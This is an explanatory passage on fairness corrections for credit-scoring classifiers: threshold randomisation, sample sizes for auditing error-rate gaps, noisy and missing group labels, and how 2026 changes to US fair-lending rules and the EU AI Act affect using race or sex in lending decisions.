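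The lender could treat each combination of group and sex as a separate group. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) does this with COMPAS data, using four combinations of race and sex. But this protects only the subgroups the lender defines. Under equalized odds, it also makes randomness harder to avoid, since four ROC curves are unlikely to cross at one useful point.

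The rule doesn't guarantee that similar individuals are treated similarly. With thresholds of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, two people who each have a 40% chance of repaying get opposite decisions if they belong to different groups. If the rule uses a lottery, two people in the same group with identical files can also get opposite decisions. Some people will consider this fair because both had the same chance beforehand.

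Randomizing between two thresholds also creates sudden jumps in an applicant's chance of a loan. In Small and colleagues' example, which uses credit scores and equalized odds, a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, though the first is only 1.03 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, even though the applicant with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has.

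Small and colleagues replace the jumps with curves that raise the chance of acceptance smoothly with the score. They call for "individual odds", meaning that any chance of acceptance available to someone in one group must be available at some score in every other group. On the credit data, the curves changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points and kept the error rates almost equal, so a lender that must randomize has little reason to keep the jumps. But the curves still differ between groups, so two people with the same score can have different chances. Small and colleagues don't count this as a violation of individual fairness, because they assume that people from different groups are too different to be called similar. Someone who rejects that assumption can still object that the smoother rule treats similar people differently.

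## What data, group labels and legal permission does it need?

Hardt and colleagues assumed that a lender knows each group's error rates exactly, knows every applicant's group, and may use the group in its decisions. Few real lenders meet all three conditions. The third is the hardest for American lenders to meet, because federal regulations bar them from using race or sex as a variable in a credit score.

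### Sampling error in the running example

Group 1's true positive rate of 0.6 is estimated from 200 qualified people. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the real rate could easily be between 0.53 and 0.67. Group 0's rate of 0.9 is estimated from 600 qualified people, and its standard error is 1.2 points.

The lottery in the equal opportunity rule reduces this error because it makes group 1's new true positive rate 0.75 plus a quarter of the original one. If the original rate is really 0.53, the corrected rate is 0.88 instead of 0.9. A cutoff on the score doesn't reduce the error in this way. A cutoff of 0.3 accepts 180 of the 200 qualified people, but this estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the real rate could be as low as 0.86 or as high as 0.94.

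Even with the lottery, equal true positive rates on the fitting data do not guarantee equal rates on new people. If the lender applies the rule to another 1,500 applicants from the same population, the measured gap between the two groups' true positive rates will have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of five points would not be unusual.

Sampling error can also cause the jump described earlier between very different optimal rules. If the classifier had refused 74 qualified people in group 1 instead of 80, with every other count the same, the best rule would have lowered group 0's true positive rate to about 0.62. A count of 80 in a sample of this size typically varies by about nine, so a second sample could plausibly produce the jump.

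### How large a sample can rule out a gap?

Woodworth and colleagues gave a sample size that is always sufficient to check a classifier. Their test measures the gaps between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates, and flags the classifier if either gap exceeds α/2. Suppose the sample contains more than

n = 16·log(32/δ) / (α²·min P_ya)

people, where log is the natural logarithm and P_ya is the share of all people who have outcome y and belong to group a. Then, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the test passes a classifier that has no gap and flags one whose larger gap is at least α. For gaps in between, it may do either.

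For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 10,300 people in the smallest cell. The lender therefore needs about 103,000 people in total if that cell holds 10% of them, and more than a million if it holds 1%, although it can avoid most of that increase by collecting extra records from the small group. Halving α quadruples these numbers.

This is a worst-case bound, and a lender can usually manage with far fewer applicants. If qualified members of each group make up 10% of applicants, the normal approximation suggests that about 8,000 people are enough to run the same test on true positive rates alone. In the running example, the formula requires about 77,500 applicants to detect a gap of 0.1, and with 1,500 it guarantees detection only of gaps above 0.72. Yet the lender's actual gap of 0.3 is about eight standard errors from zero, so it almost certainly exists.

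The bound doesn't grow with the model's complexity, because the test concerns the decisions of one finished classifier. A neural network with a million parameters needs no larger test sample than a one-page scorecard. But the lender must test on people whose records it did not use for training. If it tests many classifiers and reports the one that looks fairest, it must also allow for the extra chances of a mistake. One way is to divide δ by the number of classifiers, which roughly doubles the required sample for 1,000 classifiers.

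Woodworth and colleagues measured the gap separately among qualified people and among unqualified people so that unfairness to small groups would be visible. If they had compared shares of the whole population, a group whose qualified members made up 1% of everyone could never produce a gap of more than one percentage point, even if the lender refused all of them. Their definition also gives the lender a reason to collect enough data on such a group.

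### When the group labels are wrong

A lender may have to guess people's groups from their names, buy the labels from another company or pay people to assign them. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether the correction still helps if it is fitted using some wrong labels but applied using correct ones. For example, an employer might fit its rule on old records with guessed genders, then ask new applicants for theirs.

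They proved that correction for equalized odds never widens either gap if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the classifier's predictions.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most 1, and neither share is 1.

If the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to less than 1, any existing gap gets strictly smaller. This second condition still holds when 40% of the labels in each group are wrong, or 70% in one group and 20% in the other.

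The first condition is harder to meet. Awasthi and colleagues give an example that meets it, in which gender is guessed from height while the classifier predicts job performance from school grades. A lender that guesses race from an applicant's address, and also uses the address to predict default, will probably violate the condition, because the people whose race it gets wrong will also have unusual scores for their group. Awasthi and colleagues also constructed cases in which a moderate violation of the first condition, or a minimal violation of the second, made the corrected classifier less fair than the original.

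Wrong labels weaken the correction because they mix the two groups, which makes the classifier look fairer than it is. In the running example, suppose 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The true positive rates then appear to be about 0.88 and 0.73, so the lender sees a gap of 0.15 instead of 0.3. Under equal opportunity, the lender's program keeps every decision in group 1 and withdraws about 17% of the acceptances in group 0. If the lender applies this rule using people's true groups, the real gap falls by half, to 0.15. If the labels are just as unreliable at the time of the decision, the gap falls only to about 0.2.

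This rule makes about 328 errors, fewer than the 392.5 with correct labels, because it removes only half of the gap. But it does not help group 1, whose true positive rate stays at 0.6, and it rejects more of the qualified people in group 0.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their result on a survey of 1,885 people's personalities and drug use. One model predicted each person's gender from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and was wrong 40% of the time. A second model predicted whether the person had used a particular drug in the past decade. They then corrected the second model using either the predicted or the true genders, and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data. For three of the drugs, the table shows the gaps that remained after correction with predicted genders.

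| Drug | Gap in true positive rates, before → after | Gap in false positive rates, before → after | Error rate: uncorrected / guessed genders / true genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 0.085 → 0.076 | 0.106 → 0.065 | 31.7% / 33.9% / 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 0.074 → 0.064 | 0.132 → 0.100 | 35.1% / 36.9% / 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 0.092 → 0.091 | 0.052 → 0.073 | 21.4% / 22.7% / 25.5% |

Most of the gaps narrowed only slightly, and one of the gaps for cannabis widened. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, which is plausible because correcting with the true genders also widened that gap.

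In another experiment, they corrupted the group labels in the COMPAS data on reoffending and in a dataset on income. When they changed labels at random, the results resembled the theory's predictions. When they changed labels only for people the classifier had misclassified, which violates the first condition, the gaps in the income data grew sharply even at moderate levels of corruption. A lender that doesn't know why its group labels are wrong should therefore check the corrected rule on a smaller set of people whose groups it knows for certain.

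Awasthi and colleagues proved their guarantee only for equalized odds with two groups. They expected it to extend to equal opportunity but left the proof to later work. The example above is consistent with that extension.

### When the lender doesn't know the group at all

If the lender can't learn an applicant's group at the time of the decision, it can instead use the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. Xian and Zhao developed a correction that does this, which researchers call attribute-blind.

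As shown earlier, a lender that knows the group and weights both kinds of error equally should accept a person in group a with score r if

1 − r < r + λ_a·r/P(Y = 1, A = a).

Xian and Zhao's method replaces the last term, which depends on the group, with an average over the groups to which the person might belong:

1 − r < r + Σ_a λ_a·P(Y = 1, A = a | X = x)/P(Y = 1, A = a).

The new quantity, P(Y = 1, A = a | X = x), is the probability that a person with these features is qualified and belongs to group a. If the features determine the group, this probability equals r for that group and zero for the other, and the two formulas agree.

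With the running example's multipliers, λ_1 = 0.2 and λ_0 = −0.2, the cutoff becomes 1/(1.5 + 2π), where π is the probability that the applicant, if qualified, belongs to group 1. The cutoff is still 0.67 for people known to be in group 0 and 0.29 for people known to be in group 1, and it is 0.4 for someone equally likely to be in either. The lender would have to refit the multipliers, though, because uncertainty about the group weakens their effect.

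The lender still needs group labels for some people to train the model that predicts π. Xian and Zhao guarantee fairness only if that model is multicalibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual shares both overall and within many overlapping subsets of people. The further the model is from multicalibration, the larger the gap that can remain. Separately, errors in the original score reduce accuracy, most of all when the lender permits only a very small gap.

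Not knowing the group also reduces accuracy, even if all the probabilities are correct. Suppose the lender in the example has only the classifier's yes/no decisions and a proxy for group, such as neighbourhood, that is correct for 80% of the people in each group. Suppose also that the proxy's errors are unrelated to repayment or to the classifier's decisions.

| What the lender knows | True positive rate in both groups | Expected errors |
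|---|---|---|
| The group | 90% | 392.5 |
| The proxy, best rule | 54% | 443 |
| The proxy, best rule with a high true positive rate | 92% | 454 |

With the proxy, the rule with the fewest errors refuses everyone the classifier refused, plus a random half of the accepted applicants whose proxy indicates group 0. This leaves both groups worse off than under the original classifier. The alternative in the last row keeps every acceptance and also accepts everyone whose proxy indicates group 1. It makes only 11 more errors, so a lender that wanted to help group 1 could reasonably choose it.

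### Two kinds of discrimination

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact arises when a policy that doesn't mention any such characteristic disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without a legitimate justification.

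A lender that sets a lower cutoff for one race treats applicants differently because of their race, even if it does so to reduce unequal effects. Using one cutoff for everyone would avoid this disparate treatment but leave a gap in true positive rates, which someone could cite in a disparate-impact claim.

The conflict is less direct for some groupings. In the Philadelphia Fed study, Meursault and colleagues varied the cutoff by neighbourhood income, which federal credit law doesn't list as a protected characteristic. But a lender that chose neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race would face the same objection.

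### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance and people who exercise their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026.

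The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official text of those amendments, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. But "besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable," a restriction that predates the amendments. A lender might argue that a separate cutoff for each group isn't a variable in the score, but the act's general ban on discrimination still covers using an applicant's race or sex to decide the application.

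Regulation B restricts which personal characteristics lenders may ask about. If it allows a lender to use such information only to self-test its compliance, the lender can't consider it when judging creditworthiness. The lender may therefore be able to measure the gap between groups but not apply the correction that would close it.

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The 2026 amendments removed this test and state that ECOA doesn't provide for it. A guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says that the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, and that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation.

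The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA has no language about the effects of an action, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. It also worries that the threat of these claims leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which ECOA forbids. A 2025 executive order also tells federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

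Opponents point to the act's history. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulations at the time, adopted the effects test in 1977. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed its proposal, and many commenters argued that disparate-impact claims matter more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The CFPB replied that legislative history can't outweigh the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA.

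On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the CFPB's amendments to its fair lending rules. Rouzer (2026) notes in their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, that applicants of colour were more likely to be refused a mortgage in 2023, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. This is the second challenge to the amendments, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

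For a lender considering Hardt and colleagues' method, the amendments remove one reason to close a gap but don't give it permission to use separate cutoffs. They also narrow a possible exception for special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA permits to help people who would otherwise be refused credit. For-profit lenders could previously limit these programmes to people of a particular race or sex, but the amendments forbid that. The ban doesn't cover non-profit lenders or programmes that federal or state law expressly authorises.

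Disparate impact law still applies to some lending. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and some states have their own rules. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including those in lending.

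New Jersey adopted an especially broad disparate-impact rule in late 2025, and mortgage lenders have challenged it in federal court. According to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. Their argument is strong if separate cutoffs are the only way to reduce a gap, but there are often other ways. With better data, such as the payment records in the running example, a lender can close most of a gap using one cutoff for everyone, without knowing any applicant's group.

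### Does hiding the group solve the legal problem?

An attribute-blind method, which does not use the applicant's recorded race or sex when making a decision, can still involve disparate treatment. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova argued that a method fitted with group labels can treat people differently through other features that reveal their group, even if the labels are hidden at the time of the decision. It does so less openly and less accurately than a method that uses the labels directly.

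The rule based on the 80% proxy illustrates the problem. Of the 120 qualified people in group 1 whom the classifier accepted, 24 have a proxy that wrongly indicates group 0. The lender withdraws loans from 12 of them on average, although the correction was supposed to help their group. Another 108 qualified people, all in group 0, are certain to keep their loans because their proxy wrongly indicates group 1. Using separate cutoffs based on people's actual group would avoid both mistakes.

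The CFPB's amendments allow neutral criteria unless a lender uses them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. A method that estimates each applicant's probability of belonging to a group, and lowers the cutoff as that probability rises, seems to fit this description closely because it intentionally advantages some applicants.

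Defenders of attribute-blind methods can reply that estimating an applicant's race differs from knowing it, and that many ordinary features correlate with race. This reply is most convincing for a model that weights those features by how well they predict repayment, and much weaker for Xian and Zhao's rule, which includes an explicit estimate of the group. Lipton and colleagues' argument supports using the group openly if the aim is to equalise outcomes, but it doesn't make doing so lawful.

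### Equal treatment and sensitive data in the European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers access to services, has no equivalent general defence for direct discrimination.

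A higher cutoff for one ethnic group is therefore hard to defend, even if its purpose is to equalise true positive rates. Different cutoffs for women and men are hard to defend too. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different prices based on statistics about risk, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. EU law does allow member states to take positive action, meaning measures that compensate for past or present disadvantages, but a private lender couldn't safely rely on that permission without a national law behind it.

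Getting the group labels is a separate obstacle. European data protection law specially restricts data about ethnic origin, religion and health, among other things, but not data about sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as originally passed, let providers of high-risk AI systems, including credit-scoring systems, process the restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

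Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have changed this part of the act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (July 29, 2026) reports that the amendments are in force and postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The permission to use sensitive data is now in a new Article 4a. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The provider must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, protect it with state-of-the-art security and delete it after correcting the bias.

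Article 4a also extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary written before the final vote, the permission also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its scores could therefore qualify if the possible bias threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or could lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities supported the reform's general aim, but Mondaq lists this wider use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the proposal.

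The permission better suits corrections that need group data only temporarily. If a lender uses ethnicity data to find a gap and then improves a model that treats everyone alike, it can delete the data afterwards. Hardt and colleagues' rule needs every new applicant's group for as long as the lender uses it, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. An attribute-blind rule would need the labels only for fitting, although any estimate it makes of someone's ethnicity may itself count as sensitive data.

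Article 4a gives a lender grounds for using ethnicity data to find, for example, that it accepts 90% of qualified applicants in one group and 60% in another. But the law on direct discrimination still determines whether the lender may then set a separate cutoff for each group.
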